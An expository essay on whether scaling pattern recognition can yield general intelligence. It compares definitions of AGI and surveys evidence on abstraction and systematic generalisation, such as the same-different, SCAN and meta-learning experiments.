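# Whether scaling pattern recognition can yield general intelligence, and how general ability is measured

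## The claim to be judged and the terms it uses

Pattern recognition, in machine learning, means using statistical regularities in examples to learn how to map inputs to outputs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, for instance, by reducing its mistakes on a large stock of labelled pictures, without being given a rule for telling them apart. The claim at issue, usually called the scaling hypothesis, is that such systems acquire abstract concepts and general intelligence once they are large enough, without any different kind of ingredient. In the essayist Gwern's version, intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a scale that was still out of reach when he wrote.

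The idea has roots in the late 1950s, when the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units with experience. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, hand-written rules had displaced that approach by 1971, and today's language models are a return to it. How far the approach can go is disputed, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats this as arguably the central disagreement in forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the range of human ability. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, finds betting against scaling "quite misguided", though he grants, in The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, that the models seem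 much worse than people at very long tasks that need judgment. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models will be enough to reach human level. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what the words mean.

### Learning from examples

A neural network calculates in layers. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the results and passes a signal to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible label. Before training, the weights are random and the scores are useless. For each labelled picture, the training algorithm compares the scores with the right label, works out whether raising or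 lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, and moves the weight a little in that direction. After enough pictures, the network can label photographs that were not among its examples. In the process, it can learn to detect features that no programmer specified. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote, describes early layers that respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers that combine these into faces or objects.

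Most of a network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, are weights. A model's size usually means its number of parameters. According to Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion.

A language model learns by the same procedure, with text in place of pictures. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is the start of a passage and the label is the token that came next, so the text supplies its own labels. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next token more probable. This first stage of training is called pre-training, and for a leading model it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To write, the trained model picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and repeats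 the process.

Predicting the next token is a narrow task, but the text can be about anything. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an example from the GPT-2 period. Given a list of houses with their prices and floor areas, the model continues the list by fitting a rough line through the numbers, although that exact problem was not in its training data. The anecdote does not settle whether this is the beginning of general ability, as a believer in scaling would say, or one more regularity in a very large collection, as a sceptic would say.

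After pre-training, developers also use computation for reinforcement learning and when the model answers questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make rewarded behavior more likely. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of a mathematical answer or a piece of code. Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while answering, for example to write a long chain of reasoning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the effect of such reasoning with a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model that didn't write out its reasoning answered that it was a sugar cube, while one that did tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the riddle and settled on the coffee bean.

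Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is near 1 if the systems that do best on law questions also do best on chemistry, and near 0 if a system's rank in one subject doesn't help predict its rank in the other. Psychologists calculate a general factor, the single dimension that best summarises the correlations among many tests.

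### Categories and relations

An abstraction, as the claim uses the term, is a concept or rule that applies even to cases that share no surface features with the examples it was learned from. "Same as", "inside" and "one more than" are abstractions. A pair of identical cats and a pair of identical teapots both show the relation "same as", though the two pairs look almost nothing alike. "Cat", by contrast, is a perceptual category, because cats look more like one another than like teapots, and a network can find that likeness in the pixels. Engineers also use "abstract" for whatever the deeper layers of a network respond to, which can include perceptual categories such as faces.

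Suppose a system sees pairs of coloured squares and learns to answer "same" to two red ones and "different" to a red one beside a blue one. It could get a perfect score by learning the relation between the squares, or by learning only that red on both sides of the picture earns the answer "same". Distinguishing these cases requires a change of material, such as playing the system pairs of notes, which psychologists call a transfer test. A system that had learned the relation would find two identical notes no harder than two red squares, but one that had learned only the rule about red could not apply it to notes, because they have no colour or sides.

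Honeybees, which have fewer than a million neurons, pass a real version of this test. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews experiments in which a bee entered a Y-shaped maze past a sample, such as a coloured disc, and found sugar water only in the arm that showed the same colour. After 60 trials the experimenters replaced the colours with new black-and-white gratings, and the bees chose the grating that matched the sample. Bees also transferred what they had learned between odours and colours. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the bees were right about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

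Cope and colleagues then built a network modeled on the bee brain that learns the task and transfers it to new stimuli. A reduced version with a handful of units does the same. It works because the network responds more weakly to a stimulus it has just received. One unit fires only when a stimulus is not a repeat, and training adjusts how strongly this unit inhibits the signal to go forward. If matching is rewarded, the inhibition grows stronger and the network avoids stimuli that are not repeats. This adjustment doesn't depend on which stimuli were used in training, so the learned behavior transfers to new ones.

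The bees may have a concept of sameness, or they may only be recognising something familiar. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, a review of animal cognition, credits them with a transfer across the senses that nobody had shown even in non-human primates, but leaves open whether associative processes could explain it. Giurfa thinks they could not, because simple association would tie the bees to the stimuli they had met. The problem is not limited to bees, and *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), a study of vision networks, warns that very different algorithms might produce the same behaviour. A transfer test can therefore establish that a rule extends beyond its examples, but it does not identify the mechanism.

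### Three questions in one claim

The claim combines three questions that can have different answers: whether a system acquires abstractions, whether its ability is general, and whether scale produced either. By the behavioural standard, the bee model does acquire an abstraction, because it transfers sameness to new stimuli. Its ability is not general, since even the full version can otherwise do only a few simple associative tasks. Scale did not produce the abstraction, because the model is very small.

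In computer vision, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues trained networks to sort images of two objects into "same" and "different" (*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, 2023). The objects were line squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, or photographed objects. Networks that started from random weights did no better than chance on new squiggles. Another network of the same design, with 86 million parameters, was first trained on captioned images and then on squiggles alone. It scored 97.7% on characters, 99.1% on textured shapes and 96.7% on photographs. These are medians of five runs, and one run in five did substantially worse.

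The choice of pictures for the further training mattered much. When trained on photographs instead of squiggles, the same pre-trained network scored 100% on new photographs and 99.8% on textured shapes, but only 68.0% on characters and 50.0%, or chance level, on squiggles. A perfect score on the kind of picture used in training did not guarantee that the network could apply the relation to figures without colour or texture.

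Even the successful network had learned to answer only one question about pairs of pictures, which is far from general ability. The role of scale is less clear. The network had the same number of parameters with and without pre-training, so size alone did not make the difference. Pre-training did, but it added both more data and a different kind of data, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

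Generality is the hard part to judge in large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult benchmarks and fail at some basic tasks. A high average over many tests could come from one broad competence or from many narrow ones that training supplied separately. It could even come with little abstraction, if the training set were large enough to contain an example resembling nearly every test question.

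### Two senses of scaling

In the narrow sense, scaling means using more parameters, data and computation in pre-training without changing the method. In the broad sense, it means using more computation at any stage, including reinforcement learning and reasoning at answer time. Much of the public disagreement is between people who use the word in different senses.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, uses "scaling" in the narrow sense. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that "pure scaling", which means adding more and more data and graphics chips, had failed to produce AGI after an investment of about half a trillion dollars. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is not sceptical of neural networks, but he uses the word in the same sense. In November 2025 he described pre-training to Patel as "a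 particular scaling recipe" that will eventually run out of data, and he doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said of the move to reinforcement learning, "I wouldn't even call it scaling". He was most bothered that the models generalise dramatically worse than people do.

Amodei uses the broad sense. His "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he dates to 2017, names seven things that matter: computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can scale without limit, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable. Predicting the next token is one such objective and earning a reward is another, so the hypothesis included reinforcement learning from the start. He told Patel that results on a wide variety of reinforcement-learning tasks improve log-linearly, which means that each doubling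 of training adds about the same amount to the score. He likens this to the scaling laws of pre-training, which relate a model's error to its size, data and computation. Patel had pointed out that no such law for reinforcement learning was public, so accepting the comparison partly means trusting Anthropic. Amodei also concedes that it is a "genuine puzzle" why models need trillions of tokens when no human encounters trillions of words.

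Marcus and Amodei could both be right. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after pre-training and from computation at the time of use, not just from larger models. This counts somewhat against the view that the narrow recipe is sufficient, and it is what someone who believes in the broad recipe would expect.

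The broad sense also has a weakness. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the transformer (the 2017 network design on which language models run), training from human feedback and test-time compute among the landmark discoveries behind present chatbots. A gain that Amodei would credit to the blob can therefore be credited just as fairly to a new idea. If every discovery counts as "scaling" once somebody runs it on more chips, no result could count against the claim. The useful question is how much of a gain more computation would have produced with the method held fixed.

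### The order of the judgement

General intelligence has to be defined first, because a machine may qualify under one definition but not another. The arguments come next, because some thinkers hold that pattern recognition cannot yield abstraction even in principle, and if they were right there would be little left to measure.

The discussion of measurement starts with people, because psychologists have long measured human abilities. The general factor in human test scores gives "general" a statistical meaning, and the same calculation on AI benchmark scores shows whether machines have a comparable factor. A single factor can hide large gaps, so tests of the component abilities show what is missing. Tests on unfamiliar tasks measure how much experience a system needs to learn something new.

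Any of those scores might mislead. Changing the surface details of a task shows whether a success came from the concept or from a shortcut, and the activity inside a network can reveal whether it represents the relation. Another check is whether a given score reflects the same ability in a machine as in a person. The contribution of scale comes after these checks, because an ability has to be real before anyone can credit it to a cause. The last step is to consider the answers on abstraction, generality and scale together and decide how much of the original claim they support.

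## Choosing a definition of general intelligence

People can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent, because they define the term differently. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used several rival kinds of definition to assess the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions that count performance on tasks. It failed under definitions based on human ability tests, on efficiency in learning new skills, or on graded levels of capability. Under definitions based on economic work, the claim could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing the definitions, from 2024 and 2025 sources, and in scoring them, so another scorer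 might get somewhat different results.

Definitions also differ in the level of ability they require. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several. Marcus's requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires a machine to beat the smartest people at every cognitive skill. A machine could meet the first standard decades before the second, or only ever meet one of them.

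### Reward across all computable environments

The broadest definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), who wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs, flies and chatbots. In *Universal Intelligence*, they compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically to produce a formula.

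An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which succeeds half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that notices can do better by changing its guess. Chess and exams fit the same scheme. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn what to do from the rewards.

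Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, provided that the rewards never add up to more than 1. They write V(π, μ) for the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop, while a long random string has a high one. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is then

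Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments.

The factor 2^(−K) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its program. Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because equal probabilities over infinitely many environments cannot add up to 1. Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will answer that 10 comes next, although a longer formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58. They argue that an agent that prefers simple patterns should do well on average, even if it sometimes fails. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights.

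The weights can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose there were only two environments, with K = 2 and K = 5, which gives them weights of 0.25 and about 0.031. Agent A earns 1 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one, so it scores 0.25. Agent B earns 0.5 and 1, so it scores 0.125 + 0.031, or about 0.16. B ranks below A even though its unweighted average is higher, 0.75 against 0.5. Even with its perfect result in the complex environment, B would need more than 0.875 in the simple one to overtake A. An environment whose program is 20 bits longer than another's counts about a millionth as much.

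This is why IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. Describing chess takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because that learner can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. They are unsure how well people would score, but suggest that a person's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

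### Why nobody can compute the score

Finding K means finding the shortest program that works, which requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those keep running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which will eventually stop. A researcher can therefore find a short program for an environment but cannot, in general, prove that no shorter one exists. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and try to approximate it. The 2007 paper had already suggested doing this by generating a large sample of environments at random, testing the agent in each, and replacing K with a quantity that also counts a program's running time.

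Legg and Hutter do not think this makes the definition useless. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none, but mathematicians still use the definition and keep improving the checks.

The choice of programming language causes a more serious problem. In the theory, programs run on an idealised computer called a reference machine, and a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any of these machines can run another's programs with a translator, so switching machines changes K by no more than the translator's length. But a difference of a few bits can change a ranking. If a different machine swapped the lengths of the two environments in the example, to 5 and 2, A would score about 0.03 and B about 0.27.

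*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on whichever reference machine it uses. Leike and Hutter designed machines that give most of the weight to a trap, an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed routine and never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI built on such a machine keeps to the routine as long as it expects at least a little reward, however bad the routine is. Its score on an ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machines. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

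Their machines are contrived, and they call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly capable agents, and the proof does not rule this out. There is no accepted test for which machines are natural. Even if a machine had to have a short translator to some standard machine, somebody would still have to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI does better with extra exploration, meaning that it tries actions it does not yet expect to increase its reward. Its score still depends on the choice of machine, however.

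The formula has the advantage of combining breadth and learning in one quantity without using humans as the standard. But it has no threshold above which an agent counts as generally intelligent, and nobody can use it to rank two real language models with confidence.

### Depth and breadth compared with people

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) measures machines against people instead. Its grid classifies systems by performance (how well they do a task compared with humans) and generality (the range of tasks on which they reach a given standard). A narrow system handles a clearly limited set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills. The ratings of general systems below date from September 2023.

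| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | A calculator | Online workers doing tasks for a program |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a writing checker | None |
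| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a Go program | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program | None |

The percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill, so a machine's written English is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in the language. To reach a level, a general system must meet that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, though it may do much better on some. Morris and colleagues judged the language models of 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they called the models "Emerging AGI".

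Those ratings are now old. In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, said that current models were strong at code and mathematics and that seven years earlier he would probably have called them AGI. He thought they still could not learn from experience, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*.

The grid suits the uneven abilities of real systems, and researchers can at least collect human scores to compare with a machine's. Its weak points are the words "most" and "cognitive tasks", because there is no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues admit that they cannot classify systems unambiguously without a standard benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, still finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. The grid also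 has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this objection from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five grades based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

Neither the grid nor the formula depends on how a system gets its results. Legg and Hutter would accept even an impossibly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Morris and colleagues also judge a machine by what it does, because that is easier to measure than whether it thinks. A machine could therefore do well by either measure without having learned any abstractions.

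### Economic work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that does better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition appeals to companies and governments because it describes the change that would affect them most. It also offers a way to measure AI, since people already put prices on work. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition around their Virtuoso level, well above the Competent level that they think matches most other definitions.

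They also see two weaknesses. Some abilities associated with intelligence, such as artistic creativity or emotional understanding, may have no well-defined price. And if the test is the economic value a system has actually produced, the result depends on whether anyone uses the system. For example, a law requiring a human signature on every medical diagnosis could keep a capable machine out of the statistics. Morris and colleagues would therefore count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. This avoids the legal and social obstacles but gives up the best evidence, because someone has to judge from tests whether the machine could do the job.

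Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more concrete version in which a machine gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The result would be easy to judge, and the task would take many different steps in the real world. But Morris and colleagues consider it narrower than OpenAI's definition and warn that aiming only for profit could encourage harmful behaviour. A machine could also pass through a lucky investment, though repeating the test could guard against this.

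### Whether any intelligence is general

All these definitions assume that general intelligence is possible. LeCun denies this, and part of the case for his view rests on the No Free Lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that if every possible problem is equally likely, no method does better on average than any other. David Wolpert and William Macready published it for optimisation in 1997, after Wolpert had proved a similar result for learning.

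For example, suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and has to predict the third. If all eight sequences, from 000 to 111, are equally likely, no rule can beat 50%, because a 0 and a 1 are equally likely after any two digits. A program that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and one that always picks the opposite is right for the other four. But if 000 and 111 have a probability of 1/4 each and the other six sequences 1/12 each, repeating the second digit is right two times in three, and picking the opposite only one time in three.

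The uniform distribution therefore describes a world in which the past contains no information about the future. Hernández-Orallo (2016) explains in *AI Evaluation* that the theorem also holds under the somewhat weaker condition that shuffling the problems leaves their probabilities unchanged. He finds both conditions implausible for real problems, which come from physical laws and living creatures. A problem and its exact opposite are rarely equally common. When critics use the theorem against them, Legg and Hutter similarly reply that it does not apply because their weights are not uniform. Hernández-Orallo concedes, however, that in optimisation, the search for the best of many options, the possible advantage of one method over another seems to be very small.

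LeCun's argument became a public dispute in December 2025, when he said that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence was highly specialised. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains "are in fact extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He did not dispute that a brain with unlimited pen and paper was powerful in theory, but he thought such a brain would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

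In a 2026 paper, LeCun and colleagues take the argument further, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot see their own blind spots. Even under ideal conditions, the brain covers "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

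The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different signals, and every way of sorting those signals into "yes" and "no" is a possible visual task. The number of such tasks is 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000. A brain that stored a few quadrillion bits could be in at most 2^(a few quadrillion) states, so it could learn only a tiny fraction of them. But almost all of those tasks are random sortings that nobody has any reason to learn. The fraction is tiny because the count again assumes a uniform distribution, which gives a patternless task the same weight as recognising a face.

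François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to be better at many physical tasks, such as running and climbing, so it is useful to speak of general fitness. Yet the human body suits a narrow range of conditions, and no amount of training would let anyone live on the sea floor. General fitness means fitness across the range of things that human bodies do. Chollet agrees with LeCun that people are specialised, but he thinks the word "general" still has meaning.

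LeCun and his co-authors reject this answer. They argue that a definition claiming true generality conflicts with the No Free Lunch theorem, while one limited to human abilities is not general at all. The second objection holds only if "general" means "universal", which it never has in ordinary use. A general hospital treats the illnesses its patients have, not every illness a conceivable organism could get. The paper instead proposes a system that can learn to outperform people at everything "important" they do and can cover the gaps in their abilities. This definition also depends on someone's choice of what is important.

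LeCun is right that a definition of general intelligence should specify which tasks it covers and how much each one counts. The range of human cognitive tasks is the practical choice for judging the claim about scaling, because people can take the same tests for comparison.

### One imagined system under each definition

A system could answer questions about law, medicine and history as well as a specialist and follow a long argument, but retain nothing once a session ends. A user who taught it a new card game on Monday would have to teach it the game again on Tuesday.

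Legg and Hutter's formula would give the system a score but sets no threshold for general intelligence. The system's medical knowledge would add almost nothing to that score, because environments where such knowledge helps take long programs to describe and so get very little weight. The score would depend mainly on how quickly the system picks up simple patterns. In one of Legg and Hutter's test environments, the agent earns a reward whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time, so it only needs to remember one action. The system's lack of memory between sessions would do little harm here, but much more where the pattern takes longer than a session to emerge.

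Whether the system counts as general on the Levels of AGI grid depends on how much learning the General column requires. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a prerequisite for generality. If the system must retain what it learns after a session ends, it is narrow, however many subjects it knows. But they put the ChatGPT of 2023 in the General column, and it could not train itself on its conversations either, so learning within a session may be enough. In that case the system is at least Emerging AGI. It would be Competent AGI if it matched the median skilled adult on most tasks, even with long-term learning among the exceptions.

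Applying OpenAI's economic definition would require a survey of jobs. The system could answer a stream of unrelated legal questions, but it would make a poor manager because it would forget its staff and their projects every evening. Whether it could do "most" valuable work depends on how much of that work relies on what workers learn on the job, which a knowledge test doesn't measure.

The system would fail a definition that requires a machine to match a well-educated adult in each of ten abilities, since storing new memories is one of them. Chollet's measure, how efficiently a system acquires new skills, would not count the facts it has stored, though the system might still do well on puzzles short enough to solve in one session. The general factor cannot be used to judge one system alone, because it is calculated from how scores vary across many test-takers.

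LeCun would not call either the system or a person general. By his preferred standard, adaptability, the system would do badly at anything that takes more than one session to learn. It would also fall short of Hassabis's standard, the ability to learn anything computable, because that requires memory the system can keep filling. Its developers could get around this by adding software that takes notes during each session and loads them into the next. With good enough notes, the system could keep the manager's job and perhaps move up a level on the grid, even though the network would be no larger and would have had no further training.

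## What arguments alone can settle about pattern recognition and abstraction

Some thinkers have argued that a system that learns from statistical regularities cannot acquire abstract concepts, however large it is. Others have argued that a large enough system will inevitably acquire them. The longest-running of these disputes is about how people recombine the words they know.

### Recombining known parts

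Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, and in 1988 they used it to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. Their first premise is that human thought is systematic, and their second is that symbols explain why. If a thought has one place for the lover and another for the loved, a mind that can put John in the first and Mary in the second can also swap them. Their third premise is that a network is only a set of nodes with weighted connections, and some weights would let it handle both sentences while others would let it handle only one. They concluded that networks do not explain thought. As *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out, they allowed that a network might still implement a system of symbols, much as transistors implement a computer program.

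The third premise is true, but the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa showed that building thoughts out of symbolic parts does not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats his reply. Suppose every sentence in a grammar has the form "subject loves object", John is the only subject and Mary is the only object. The grammar builds its one sentence from parts, but it cannot produce "Mary loves John". To rule out such grammars, a defender of symbols has to add that all names can fill both places, but then a defender of networks can equally add that training finds the right weights.

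Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking what explains human thought. Critics who use Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against machines often reason that because a network need not be systematic, it cannot be, which does not follow. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces systematic networks.

### Commands the networks had not seen

In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the thought experiment into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in simplified English, made from 13 words, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and then jump. "Jump around right" means turn right and jump, four times over. Lake and Baroni trained 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time.

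When a random fifth of the commands was held back for the test, the best design got 99.8% of them right. Training on only 4% of the commands was enough to get about 93% right. This was an easy test, though, because the pieces of nearly every test command had appeared in training.

In a second test, the networks trained on commands that required up to 22 actions and then had to carry out commands that required 24 to 48. The best design carried out 20.8% of these correctly. Telling it how long each answer should be raised its accuracy to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

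In the test closest to the original argument, the networks learned "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. Someone who knows "jump", "run" and "run twice" can work out "jump twice". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. With "turn left" in place of "jump", the best score was 90.3%, probably because the networks had already seen the action of turning left combined with others in commands such as "walk left". Even then, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

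Lake and Baroni also included a few combinations with "jump" in the network's training. Its score on the others rose to 38.3% with eight combinations and 88.4% with 32. The networks generalised gradually, without learning the rule at any point.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) questioned the test, arguing that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) replaced the isolated word with new arrangements of familiar words. The networks generalised considerably better, but according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) they still had not learned the rules of combination. Baroni and Dessì (2019) then found that a convolutional network, a design that originated in image recognition, did far better than the recurrent ones without learning systematic rules. They concluded that the line between compositional and non-compositional behaviour is not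 clear-cut. This conclusion is a problem for both sides, because the original argument treats systematicity as something a mind either has or lacks.

### Practice at learning new grammars

Six years after their first SCAN experiments, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training instead of looking for a better network. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* first measured people's systematicity, which earlier writers had mostly taken for granted. Twenty-five volunteers learned an invented language for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" might mean red and "lug" blue. "Fep" meant three circles of the colour before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" reversed the order of the things on either side, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. After 14 examples, the volunteers had to carry out 10 new instructions, and 80.7% of their answers followed the rules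 exactly. A common mistake was to treat every word, including "fep", as the name of a single colour.

The network was a small transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of GPT-2's. It trained on 100,000 short tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word could mean red in one task and "repeat three times" in the next, so the network had to work out meanings from the examples in each task instead of storing them. Lake and Baroni then froze the network's weights and gave it the volunteers' language, whose grammar they had excluded from training.

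The best of ten training runs produced a network that got every instruction right when it gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it scored 82.4%, close to the human figure. Lake and Baroni had deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the human rate, so this match is less impressive than it looks. The perfect score is better evidence that the network could apply the rules.

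They also applied the method to SCAN, shuffling the meanings of the words from task to task.

| SCAN test | Best recurrent network, 2017 | Ordinary transformer, 2023 | Transformer with shuffled meanings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection of commands | 99.8% | 100% | 99.98% |
| New combinations with "jump" | 1.2% | 0.73% | 99.78% |
| New combinations with "around right" | Not tested | 48.87% | 99.96% |
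| Longer sequences of actions | 20.8% | Not given | 0% |

The improvement came from the practice. The ordinary transformer failed on "jump" almost completely, so the newer design did not explain the improvement. Size did not explain it either, and nobody had built symbols into the network. This result refutes the claim that no ordinary network can recombine known words systematically. The achievement was limited, however, because the network scored zero on longer sequences. Lake and Baroni themselves say that the method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, and that it will not by itself enable a standard network to handle tasks that differ from them.

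Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested that limit in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* and found that the 2023 network struggles to learn rules even slightly outside the range of its training. They consider the 1988 challenge unmet, as does *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. By contrast, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network that, after practice on many tasks, applied rules to combinations of colours and animals missing from its examples. Like people, it learned better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

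These results conflict less than the titles suggest, because they address different versions of the challenge. Lake and Baroni showed that an ordinary network can be systematic. A network's design alone does not guarantee systematicity, but Aizawa's argument shows that a symbolic system's design doesn't either. The remaining challenge is to learn new kinds of rule as people do, and the 2026 result is evidence that this particular network can't. We can't infer from that result how a model with a million times as many parameters would do.

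More training data might help, but the kind of data matters. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which combinations of concepts vision networks saw during training. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations. Adding more examples of combinations already in the training data was not enough to fix this, but a wider variety of combinations helped. A larger collection of web text usually contains more repetition and more variety, so its size alone does not show how much it will help.

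### What a fitted curve can do

François Chollet's argument applies to arithmetic and puzzles as well as grammar. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a smooth curve fitted to a large dataset. Training fixes the curve, and afterwards the network can only output values that lie on it. Those values are good near the training data, but further away the data do not constrain the curve. Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to handle situations unlike those already met, so he concludes that making the network bigger will not make it intelligent.

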